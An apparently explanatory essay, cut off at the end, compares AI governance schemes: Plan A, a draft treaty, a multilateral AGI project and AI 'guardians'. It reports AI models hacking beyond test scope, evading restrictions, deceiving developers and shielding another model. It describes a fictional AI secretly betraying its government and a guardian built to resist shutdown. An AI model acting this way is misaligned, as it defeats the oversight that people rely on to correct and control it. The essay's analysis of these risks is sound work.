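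Each country would regulate its own companies and check what the others were doing, without a single global regulator. The EA Forum post *total research transparency would be nice* identifies openness as the main way the rules would develop. If one government sees something worrying in the other's research, the two can discuss it and perhaps agree on a ban. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compared this to the constant contact between American and Soviet staffs during the Second World War, when hundreds of people planned together although their governments distrusted each other. Other countries would get access to AI and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

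The necessary inspections might not work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to check sensitive information. However, Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment rates much of the core work as not started or behind schedule. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since Kokotajlo's team expects verification to make a new data centre only about 0.1% to 1% more expensive.

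The two proposals differ mostly over how long an agreement could last. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the American-Russian arms treaties a few decades before lapsing in 2026. He also cites the project's estimate that a secret programme using the missing 1.5% of chips would need a little over a decade to become decisive. On this view, a long halt would probably end in another race. Nate Soares, of the institute that produced the draft treaty, prefers a full shutdown. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes Soares's worry that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway. Soares still thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

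### Would anyone punish a defector?

Plan A has a more specific penalty than the draft treaty. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop the messages and destroy the data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

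The threat has to be very reliable because the plan lets computing power accumulate. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would therefore take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). Inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation might be too late.

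Even a violation that is discovered quickly might go unpunished. Davidson points out that the logic of nuclear deterrence would discourage China from destroying American data centres, since China would then lose its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and it could expect the same in return, so both countries would lose most of their economies.

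China might also end such an exchange relatively weaker. The plan lets each country keep some chips in storage, safe from destruction, in proportion to what it had before the deal. Davidson estimates that China would fall from about half of America's computing power to a tenth of it. China would thus have a strong incentive to race instead of punishing the cheat. Axelrod's players were also tempted not to punish cheats, but they had 18 others watching them.

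Forethought considers two ways to reduce the problem. AI systems could carry out the punishment automatically, or the number of chips could be frozen at first while AI improves slowly through better algorithms, which would leave less computing power for a defector to exploit. The drawbacks of the second option are that better algorithms are easier for secret projects to steal, and that models that improve by using more chips may be easier to keep safe. But starting with fewer chips keeps more options open, because building data centres later is easier than persuading people to demolish them.

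### What inspectors cannot settle

Friedman's more basic objection is that inspectors can discover whether a state has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as power shifts. Plan A attracts China by opening American research to it and giving its companies time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Better inspection won't produce an agreement if no division of power is acceptable to both.

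The same objection applies to the draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would require the United States to give up its lead. The objection also recalls the argument over the Baruch Plan, in which each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Friedman adds that Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other countries important to the chip industry would have demands of their own, and that a nervous government might be tempted to strike first because data centres are vulnerable.

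Kokotajlo's best answer is that AI could endanger its owner in a way that nuclear weapons do not. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and a country gains nothing by winning a race to build something that then destroys it. If both governments believed this, they could accept quite unequal terms. Roussel and colleagues' model of the AI race supports the general point, because both states in it pause when they consider a loss of control bad enough. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger one open to foreigners. Whether the governments would accept such terms therefore depends heavily on how likely each thinks disaster is, and inspectors cannot measure that likelihood for them.

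Rodriguez and Cox report that the Plan A team puts the chance of the plan or something like it happening at 5% to 20%, while Friedman gives a range of 3% to 15% for the individual authors. Friedman also cites the project's estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan, but he supports it because he considers the alternatives worse.

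### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less. During the opening week of the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of the technology. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026).

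Two days after that speech, Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at the White House. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. The American announcement called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese version called it an AI dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the meeting left unresolved.

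Before the Shenzhen summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After the summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi both wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

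None of these steps limits how powerful AI may become, and none comes with inspections or penalties. But they resemble the confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues would use to begin a gradual version of their treaty. Friedman, who doubts the grand bargain, also favours crisis hotlines and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The talks are therefore compatible with a stricter agreement later, but weak evidence that one is coming.

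### When rules become an agency

The four questions bring out how much these arrangements differ.

| | Moral code | Montreal Protocol | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Nobody in particular | The member states | Initially the United States and China | Mainly the United States and China, each regulating its own companies |
| Over what? | Whatever the code covers | Ozone-depleting chemicals and some related gases | AI training, chips and research | AI, chips and eventually much of the AI-driven economy |
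| How do they enforce it? | Followers withhold favours | Trade limits, money and publicity | Inspections, sanctions and possibly force | Inspections and the threat to destroy data centres |
| Who can change or end it? | Enough followers acting together | The members can amend it, and any of them can leave | The council can change it, and either great power could wreck it | The two powers can change it, and either could leave at great cost |

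A code that banned only one activity would be too narrow to count as a singleton, because the world could still go in almost any direction while everyone obeyed it. For a set of rules to steer the world, the people who follow it must be able to make new decisions together on a wide range of important matters when circumstances change, and get even the strongest states to carry them out.

The Montreal Protocol meets part of this standard. A large majority of its members, including majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries, can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds those who voted against it. In 2016 the parties also agreed to phase down a group of gases that warm the climate but do little harm to the ozone layer, although that change binds only the countries that ratify it. Members can therefore use the treaty to respond to new problems,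 as an agency would. But they could not use it to stop a war or an engineered pandemic, and a country may leave after giving a year's notice.

Most treaties are further from being an agency. States usually agree to give up a few specified freedoms, and they keep the right to withdraw. They also keep their armies, so enforcement against a great power depends on whether other states will accept the losses involved. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then left it and built a bomb. No country or organisation was both able and willing to stop it.

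The draft treaty would be stronger, since two countries with most of the world's advanced AI might be able to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. But it would still leave two agencies at the top, and a disagreement between them could end the treaty. Its scope is also narrow, so even a council that could stop every dangerous training run would have no say over taxes or borders.

Plan A might come closer to a singleton than its lack of a global regulator suggests. In the scenario, governments agree to cap economic growth at one doubling a year and confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor. Together with joint control of chips, these measures would give them power over major features of the world economy. If neither great power could leave without losing most of its industry, and both always obeyed common procedures for settling their disputes, they would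 act as one agency even though no document had created a world government. Everybody else would then live under the two governments' decisions. People in the United States would have more influence than people in most other countries because they could vote one of those governments out.

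## An AI project that becomes a world government run by people

Under Plan A, the United States and China would each try to stop the other from pulling far ahead in AI. If one project did pull far ahead, and its AI reliably followed orders, the people giving the orders might end up governing the world without anyone having founded a world government. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explore this scenario, in which people rule using AI as a tool, in Forethought's work-in-progress note on AGI and world government.

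### From a lead in AI to world power

The route has three steps:

1. The project decides what its AGI is aligned to. It may write the AI a constitution, a document that sets out how the AI should behave, but somebody has to settle unclear cases and approve changes. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and any later systems the project builds.
2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence. Unless others act quickly, this gives it a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very fast and claim the resources of space.
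3. The board decides what happens to everyone else. It could publish the AI or hand control to elected leaders, but nobody could make it do so.

The project gains more power the faster AI improves, the longer the rapid improvement lasts, and the less the project depends on outsiders. If progress stalls after a few months, rivals can catch up. If the project still has to buy machines from a Dutch factory, the Dutch government has some leverage. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that present evidence cannot rule out progress that is very fast, sustained and concentrated.

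A private company would find it hardest to keep such power, because its own government has far more force and can monitor it or take it over. A government has no such authority above it, but other states could still threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, unless they received a copy of the AI. These threats would work less well against a coalition that included the main chip-making countries. So a multilateral project, which Forethought recommends as a safeguard against autocracy, would also be more likely to become a world government.

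Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider harsher responses, such as sabotage, strikes on data centres and preventive war. They caution that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and that neither China nor the United States would lightly bomb a nuclear power. But Washington risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving at an explosive rate.

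The lead might also not be decisive. Rendall and his co-authors cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. They also cite other analysts who expect spies to erode any advantage. If Fearon is right, the project could become by far the richest power on Earth and still be unable to disarm Russia, in which case it would not be a singleton.

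### How large a lead is plausible

AI was speeding up AI research in 2026, though by much less than this scenario requires. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the American developer Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

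Other figures suggest that AI is not yet close to doing the research alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and set a target of March 2028 for an automated researcher. The company expects its overall progress to rise more slowly than the amount of code and the number of experiments it produces. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failing 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

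The gap between American and Chinese models was also fairly small. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A Mozilla report put the lag at four months for models that anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. These comparisons may miss models that companies have not released.

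A lead of a few months matters more the faster the leader is moving. At twice the old pace of research, a nine-month lead equals a year and a half of progress at the old pace. If research sped up tenfold, the same lead would equal seven and a half years, and a four-month lead more than three. Even a lead of several years might not be decisive, just as the American lead of about four years in atomic bombs probably wasn't.

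A single company therefore seems unlikely to pull far ahead of its competitors in the next year or so, but current measurements are a poor guide to what will happen once AI can do research without human help. Governments could also create a lead on purpose. Under the plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), members would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, and would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

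### Designing the project as if it might rule

Forethought's recommendations start from the idea that if the first AGI project might become a world government, its founders should presumably give it a constitution fit for one. MacAskill and Hadshar argue only that this scenario makes certain features more desirable than they would otherwise be, not that they are desirable all things considered. Government control, for example, might concentrate power further, or make losing control of AI more likely if governments handle safety less competently than companies.

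MacAskill and Hadshar want a government-led project because nobody designed corporate boards to wield political power. A private AGI might obey the chief executive, who would then be close to a dictator. If it obeyed the board instead, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it. Even if that never happened, the largest shareholders would control the de facto world government. They also expect the state to take over a private project eventually, and would rather it prepare for this than act in haste.

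The project should be multilateral so that the other governments can resist if one turns authoritarian. They illustrate this with a very simple model. Suppose that each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and that *n* leaders would have to cooperate to do it. The chance that all of them want to is

0.2^*n*,

which is 20% for one leader and 0.16% for four. The model assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent. In reality, a war or a wave of populism could affect all of them at once, and one ambitious leader could bribe or threaten the rest. Having several governments would still probably help a lot.

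How much it helps depends on the voting rules. Forethought's companion plan names nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would have 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make those decisions alone, which means *n* is one for them.

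Major decisions, such as what the AI is aligned to and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five of its eight partners. It might accept this limit because these partners could contribute money and talent, and could withhold the machines that make advanced chips if it refused.

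Forethought also proposes fixing each country's voting power in advance. After AGI, a country might increase its population very quickly by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robot carers. Under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could take control. If each country had one vote instead, about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed, weighted votes would avoid both results, though MacAskill and Hadshar admit that the weights could become badly out of proportion as populations change.

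### One ruler, a coalition or everyone

The most contentious recommendation is to give power to a coalition of democracies rather than to all countries. One practical reason is that the United States would probably refuse to give up as much power as global democracy would require, and pressing it to do so might lead it to build AGI alone.

MacAskill and Hadshar also think global democracy would add fairly little. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number of people with a say by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. The figures for the nine founders are roughly as follows.

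| Change | People who gain representation | The represented group grows |
|---|---|---|
| From one ruler to the nine founders | About 760 million | About 760 million times |
| From the nine founders to all of humanity | About 7.5 billion | About 11 times |

Measured in multiples, nearly all the gain comes from the first change, but if each person counts equally, about 90% of it comes from the second. The argument's conclusion therefore depends on which scale is right, and that depends on what representation is for.

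If the purpose is to prevent tyranny, the multiples are closer to the truth, because a handful of governments that can block one another provide most of the protection. Forethought's main concern is moral diversity, meaning that the people in charge should hold many different views and have to compromise. Here too, each extra person adds less, since a thousand people chosen at random would already hold most common views. But the founders are not a random sample, since none of them is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. Adding even one country from each of these regions might widen the range of views more than adding another hundred million Europeans.

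Representation also protects people's interests, and for this purpose each person should count equally. A government has much more reason to listen to people who can vote it out. Forethought points out that most beings who matter morally, including future people, animals and perhaps digital minds, would have no vote under either system. But they would have no vote under a dictator either, so this is hardly a reason to leave out people who could vote.

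Another argument is that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. Forethought cites a survey in which 64% of people in 24 countries approved of military rule or of a strong leader who could act "without interference from parliament or the courts". In eight countries likely to join the project, 31% did. The data come from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), based on interviews in 2023.

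Pew's own median for all 24 countries is 31%, which happens to match Forethought's figure for the likely members. A median counts every country equally, while the 64% is probably an average weighted by population, in which India, at 85%, has about two-fifths of the weight. So the typical country in the survey was no more authoritarian than the coalition, although a world electorate might be more so.

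Approving of a strong leader is also different from wanting to abolish democracy. When Pew asked people an open-ended question about what would improve democracy in their country, no more than about 1% in any country suggested replacing it with a non-democratic system. Indians were also among the strongest supporters of a democratic world government in Ghassim and Pauli's surveys. The survey doesn't explain the choice of founders either. Sweden had the lowest support for authoritarian rule, at 8%, but is not on the list, while the figure for the United States was 32%, according to Counterpoint.

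### The countries left out

Forethought concedes that its plan's list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Other countries, including China, could buy shares and votes as ordinary members. Non-members would be "in good standing" if they neither attacked members nor trained very large models without permission. They would get cheap but restricted access to the AI, trade in its products, some of the profits, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

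The founders would offer these benefits partly for their own safety. A country that expects to live under somebody else's world government might steal the AI, cut corners to build its own, or attack the data centres. Good terms would give it less reason to do any of these.

An excluded country could still object that the terms are poor. The plan reserves 10% of the shares for all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. India would get about 1% of all shares and the United States 52%, so Americans would own more than 200 times as much per person as Indians. Forethought rejected one country, one vote partly because it would give small countries a similar advantage over Americans.

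The assurances also depend on the body they are supposed to restrain. The project's members would decide who was in good standing, and once the project had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could make them keep their promise about sovereignty. In 1946 the Soviet Union worried that an atomic authority would really be under American control, and in this case the treaty itself would give Americans most of the votes.

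Forethought's best defence is that the realistic alternative may be worse. A Kenyan would probably be safer under nine governments that check one another than under the United States alone, and a project led by the United Nations might deadlock in the Security Council. Giving China's government votes would not give Chinese citizens a say in how it used them. But none of this justifies leaving out Brazil or France. The United States would keep its veto on major decisions however the other 48% of the votes were divided, so the plan could give poorer countries some of those votes for free. The drawback is that the project would raise less money for training, which the sale of shares helps to fund.

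### Whether the project would step down

Forethought wants the first arrangement to be explicitly temporary, because designing a world government is very hard and people might do it much better later with AGI's help. The draft treaty calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

The precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes and its share could never fall below 50.5%, although fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members. In return for these favourable terms, it promised to negotiate permanent ones later, and it did. The new agreements capped its share at 40% from 1973, and the American company that had managed the system gave up that role by 1979.

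A dominant country will sometimes give up control on schedule, as the United States did with Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was trading later influence it would probably have lost anyway for a quick agreement and control over the early decisions. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their soil. A project with superintelligence might expect its lead to grow, and might not need anyone's help. Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to make the trade, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce a commitment against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

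Forethought's companion plan has some physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down, and the AI's weights would stay encrypted unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock them. These measures might well stop an American president from seizing the project on the day it built AGI. They would offer less protection five years later if the AI had designed its successors and built data centres that those leaders could not shut down. Amending the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could block any permanent terms that reduced its share.

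The safeguards protect the founders only from one another. If all nine governments preferred to stay in power, the switches would not help anyone else. Voters in the nine countries could object, but they would be among the main beneficiaries. The founders could instead align the AI to stop obeying them after the deadline, but an AI that enforces a rule against its own makers is closer to an AI guardian than to a tool.

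### Rule by some people over the rest

Formally, the board would decide only about AI. But with the world's only superintelligence, it could decide almost anything else too, and the United States alone would hold a majority for most decisions. The board would control outsiders first by withholding trade and technology, and as a last resort by using whatever force its AI could provide. The founders could change the arrangement if the United States agreed, but outsiders could not change it or, once the project had a decisive strategic advantage, end it.

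Such a project would be a singleton with no AI takeover, but it is less clear whether humanity would keep control. Roughly 9% of the world's people would live in the founding countries and could vote their own leaders out. Hungary, which would have elected about 10 of the Chicago republic's 8,000 delegates, would have no vote in the project unless it bought one. If the founders gave everyone a vote when the interim period ended, most of humanity would have lost its say for only a few years. If they never did, the loss would be permanent, even if every AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

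## An AI guardian limited to keeping the peace

An AI guardian would enforce only a few rules, but it would enforce them even on the governments that built it. It would take orders about those rules only through procedures fixed in advance, whereas the people in charge of Forethought's project could order their AI to do almost anything. Supporters of a guardian hope to prevent war and a race to superintelligence without putting any person or country in charge of the world.

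### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an early version in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He thought that technology was letting small groups do more and more damage, that governments could neither stop nor track it, and that nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would treat people well. His "AI Nanny" would delay the most dangerous inventions while people worked on that last problem.

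The Nanny would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which Goertzel counts as only mildly superhuman. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots. Its makers would give it goals like these:

- Leave its own goals alone, and do not rapidly increase its own intelligence.
- Prevent technologies that would stop it from doing its job.
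- Help to end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods.
- Avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
- Stay open to thoughtful people who think it is misreading its goals.
- Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

This is a much bigger job than keeping the peace, and the Nanny would eventually hand control to another AI rather than to people. Goertzel admits that the 200-year figure is arbitrary, and suggests that people could restart the Nanny if they still had no safe successor. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would prevent dramatically superhuman AI forever.

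Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence, according to the forum wiki entry *Nanny AI*. If so, there would be little point in building the Nanny first. Goertzel expects the Nanny to be easier to build because it would not have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself into something far more intelligent. That would remove one very hard problem but leave others, such as getting the Nanny to predict what billions of people would think of actions they had never heard of.

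### Neyman's night watchman

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), the alignment researcher Eric Neyman gives the guardian a smaller job. The name comes from the "night-watchman state", an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which the government protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman wants a superintelligence to do something similar between countries. He imagines that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence, expect to reach it within a year or two, and already know how to align it. They could then end the race with a treaty centred on the night watchman.

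| Duty | Example or method | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent invasions and mass killing | Stop a war, a genocide or the release of an engineered virus | Deciding which conflicts count |
| Prevent rival superintelligences | Block or audit training runs that might produce one | Countries will want more powerful AI |
| Protect itself | Resist shutdown or changes to its aims outside agreed procedures | Its mistakes become hard to correct |
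| Prevent early claims to space | Stop Singapore from colonising part of the universe that it obtained in a trade | Deciding when claims become legitimate |
| Prevent lock-in | Stop AI from making a dictatorship permanent | Requires judging domestic politics |
| Prevent extortion in negotiations | Stop the United States from threatening to draw Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal | Hard to separate from ordinary pressure |

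Police would still deal with ordinary murders. The watchman would improve itself, and the limit on everyone else's AI would rise with it, so that countries would not be stuck with weak AI forever.

Neyman explains the rule on space with an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England trades its parts of Canada to the other major powers for all of the Milky Way outside Earth. Nobody today should honour such a treaty, because its signatories had no idea what they were giving away and did not speak for later generations. One commenter replied that people would ignore it, as most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the lands outside Europe between Spain and Portugal. But a country would be much harder to ignore if its probes had already settled a thousand star systems.

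The same commenter called the extra duties "poison pills" that would make governments less likely to accept the plan. This seems right, at least about extortion. Nearly every negotiation includes some kind of threat, and a watchman that had to decide which threats were fair would be involved in almost all of diplomacy.

#### A planned invasion of Poland

Suppose Russia prepares to invade Poland. In Neyman's account, the watchman notices and tells Russia that the invasion will fail because the watchman is far more powerful. Russia should then back down, since it would waste resources on a war it could not win. If it goes ahead anyway, the watchman destroys its weapons without injuring anyone.

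The threat has to be believable, so the watchman might need to demonstrate its strength at least once. It would also have to tell an invasion from a military exercise. If it waited until troops had crossed the border, Poles might die before it could act, but if it acted on suspicion, it might disarm a country that had planned no attack. Sabotage or soldiers without insignia would be harder to judge than columns of tanks.

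#### Agreeing on the rules

The plan has four parts:

1. The major powers negotiate a written specification of the watchman's duties. They might have to accept some ugly exceptions, such as one that lets China invade Taiwan.
2. They inspect the training closely enough to be confident that the AI learned the agreed specification and that nobody gave it a secret loyalty.
3. A court-like panel of people, AIs or both settles ambiguities. Alternatively, the watchman predicts what a named panel would agree on, or works out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength.
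4. The major powers can amend the duties or retire the watchman, but only by consensus.

Neyman would not name the United States and China in the amendment rule, because they may no longer matter much in a century. He admits that full transparency may not be achievable, but thinks the powers might still mostly trust the process.

He also compares the negotiations to those over the US Constitution, in which the states compromised on slavery and representation because they all wanted a union. But the compromise on slavery protected an atrocity for decades and ended in a civil war. If the states had built a superintelligence to enforce that compromise, abolition would have needed the slave states' consent.

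### Consensus-1

Neyman's plan depends on governments knowing what they have agreed to. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine how this could go wrong. They call their story a forecast, not a recommendation. In the more hopeful of its two endings, the leading American company slows down and aligns its AI. By July 2028, the United States has an aligned superintelligence, and China has one that its leaders wrongly believe to be aligned.

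The Chinese AI secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs then write a public peace treaty, privately agree on a different deal, and design a third AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both. The American AI reports all of this to the White House. The Chinese AI tells its government only about the public treaty.

Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it. Both countries gradually replace their chips, at the same pace, with new ones that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty. The matched pace means neither gains by backing out halfway, and they do not have to find every old chip. Once most chips on both sides run the new system, either government would have to defeat its own machines before it could attack the other, a safeguard against great powers that the Baruch Plan lacked.

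In 2030 China's AI systems help overthrow its government in a bloodless coup. Other countries join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control. The story's other ending also has a Consensus-1, but there it is a compromise between two misaligned AIs, and it wipes out humanity with biological weapons.

In both endings, inspectors could confirm that each country had installed the new AI, but this did not help people who did not know what the AI was for. The story is fiction and is not evidence of how likely such a betrayal is. But it does show that people would need a way to check a real guardian's instructions without depending on the AIs that helped write them.

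### Stopping at about human level

These guardians are all much more intelligent than people. But in mid-2026 David Matolcsi, an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity, argued that a large group of roughly human-level AIs could keep the peace. Matolcsi expects that one country or coalition will probably gain military control of the world within our lifetimes, by winning a war or through a treaty such as Plan A. He finds this alarming, but it would also end the race and remove the main excuse for building superintelligence, so he thinks AI development should stop there for a long time.

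The AIs would need enough weapons that no major power could fight them off. They would stop anyone from building superintelligence or other terrible weapons, and stop the major powers from invading one another, perhaps until all of those powers agreed to end the arrangement. Human-level AIs might be strong enough if every nuclear power cooperated. If one refused, the AIs would have to disable its arsenal. Matolcsi suggests using bee-sized drones to cut the wires, but this is only a guess.

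Matolcsi's main claim is that peacekeeping needs much less alignment than building a good superintelligence. The rules are narrow and fairly easy to understand. He says he would trust some people to enforce these rules without overstepping their authority, even if there were a billion digital copies of them. AIs about as thoughtful and well-meaning as the average AI researcher might be good enough.

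A safe superintelligence requires more, because the first AIs have to build a trustworthy successor, which has to build another, and so on. If each step had a 95% chance of preserving the original aims, the chance of preserving them through ten steps would be about 60%. Later systems might also think in concepts that no human could follow, and be so persuasive that people could not tell their advice from manipulation.

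This is a good argument that peacekeeping is the easier of the two tasks, but it doesn't show that it is easy. Nobody has ever given an army to a billion copies of one person. A human army contains people with different temperaments, some of whom may refuse a monstrous order, whereas copies would probably all obey or all refuse. The argument also applies much better to Matolcsi's guardian than to Neyman's, because a night watchman that keeps improving itself has to preserve its aims through each redesign, which is the problem Matolcsi wants to avoid and Goertzel wanted to postpone.

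Stopping at human level may be difficult too. Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that governments would find it easier to pause now. Matolcsi agrees that an earlier pause would be better and offers his plan as a fallback. By the time AI reached human level, the people who controlled the AIs would be rich, powerful and probably popular for having proved the pessimists wrong, and Matolcsi expects them to be tempted to continue.

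### Whether AI systems stay within their authority

A guardian must do its job without exceeding its authority, and AI systems in 2026 did not reliably do this. In a hacking exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute had the model Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

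Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. The models had some excuse, because their instructions wrongly said they were in a simulation with no internet connection. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. Only about 2% of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, so the results don't amount to an error rate of four in 481 million.

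Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes smaller violations, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

More than one developer has had this problem. In September OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). The model also reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It is somewhat reassuring that the company noticed before release. Developers also test for this kind of behaviour directly. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*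 (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it declines a planted opportunity to break the rules during a difficult task.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the hacking incidents to poor operational security and two alignment faults. One of these faults, a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, may be the most relevant finding for a guardian. An AI whose only task is to prevent bioterrorism might treat privacy laws, borders and the amendment procedure as obstacles, so a narrow task may not make an AI safer, though people often assume it does.

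Even very rare errors would add up. If the guardian's many copies made a billion decisions a day and exceeded their authority in one of every hundred million, they would exceed it ten times a day, sometimes while using weapons.

One remedy is to make AIs check one another. Neyman considers a version with separate branches, in which one system decides what to do, another confirms that the action is within the rules, and a third carries it out. This would catch many independent errors, but the branches might cover for each other. Anthropic has studied cases of misbehaviour in which models protected another model against a user's instructions. Using AIs from different developers might reduce this risk.

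None of these systems was built to be a guardian, and hacking exercises reward an AI for getting around barriers. The evidence is therefore a strong reason not to give such powers to the AI systems of 2026, but a much weaker reason to think that no future AI could hold them safely.

### Bargaining after war becomes impossible

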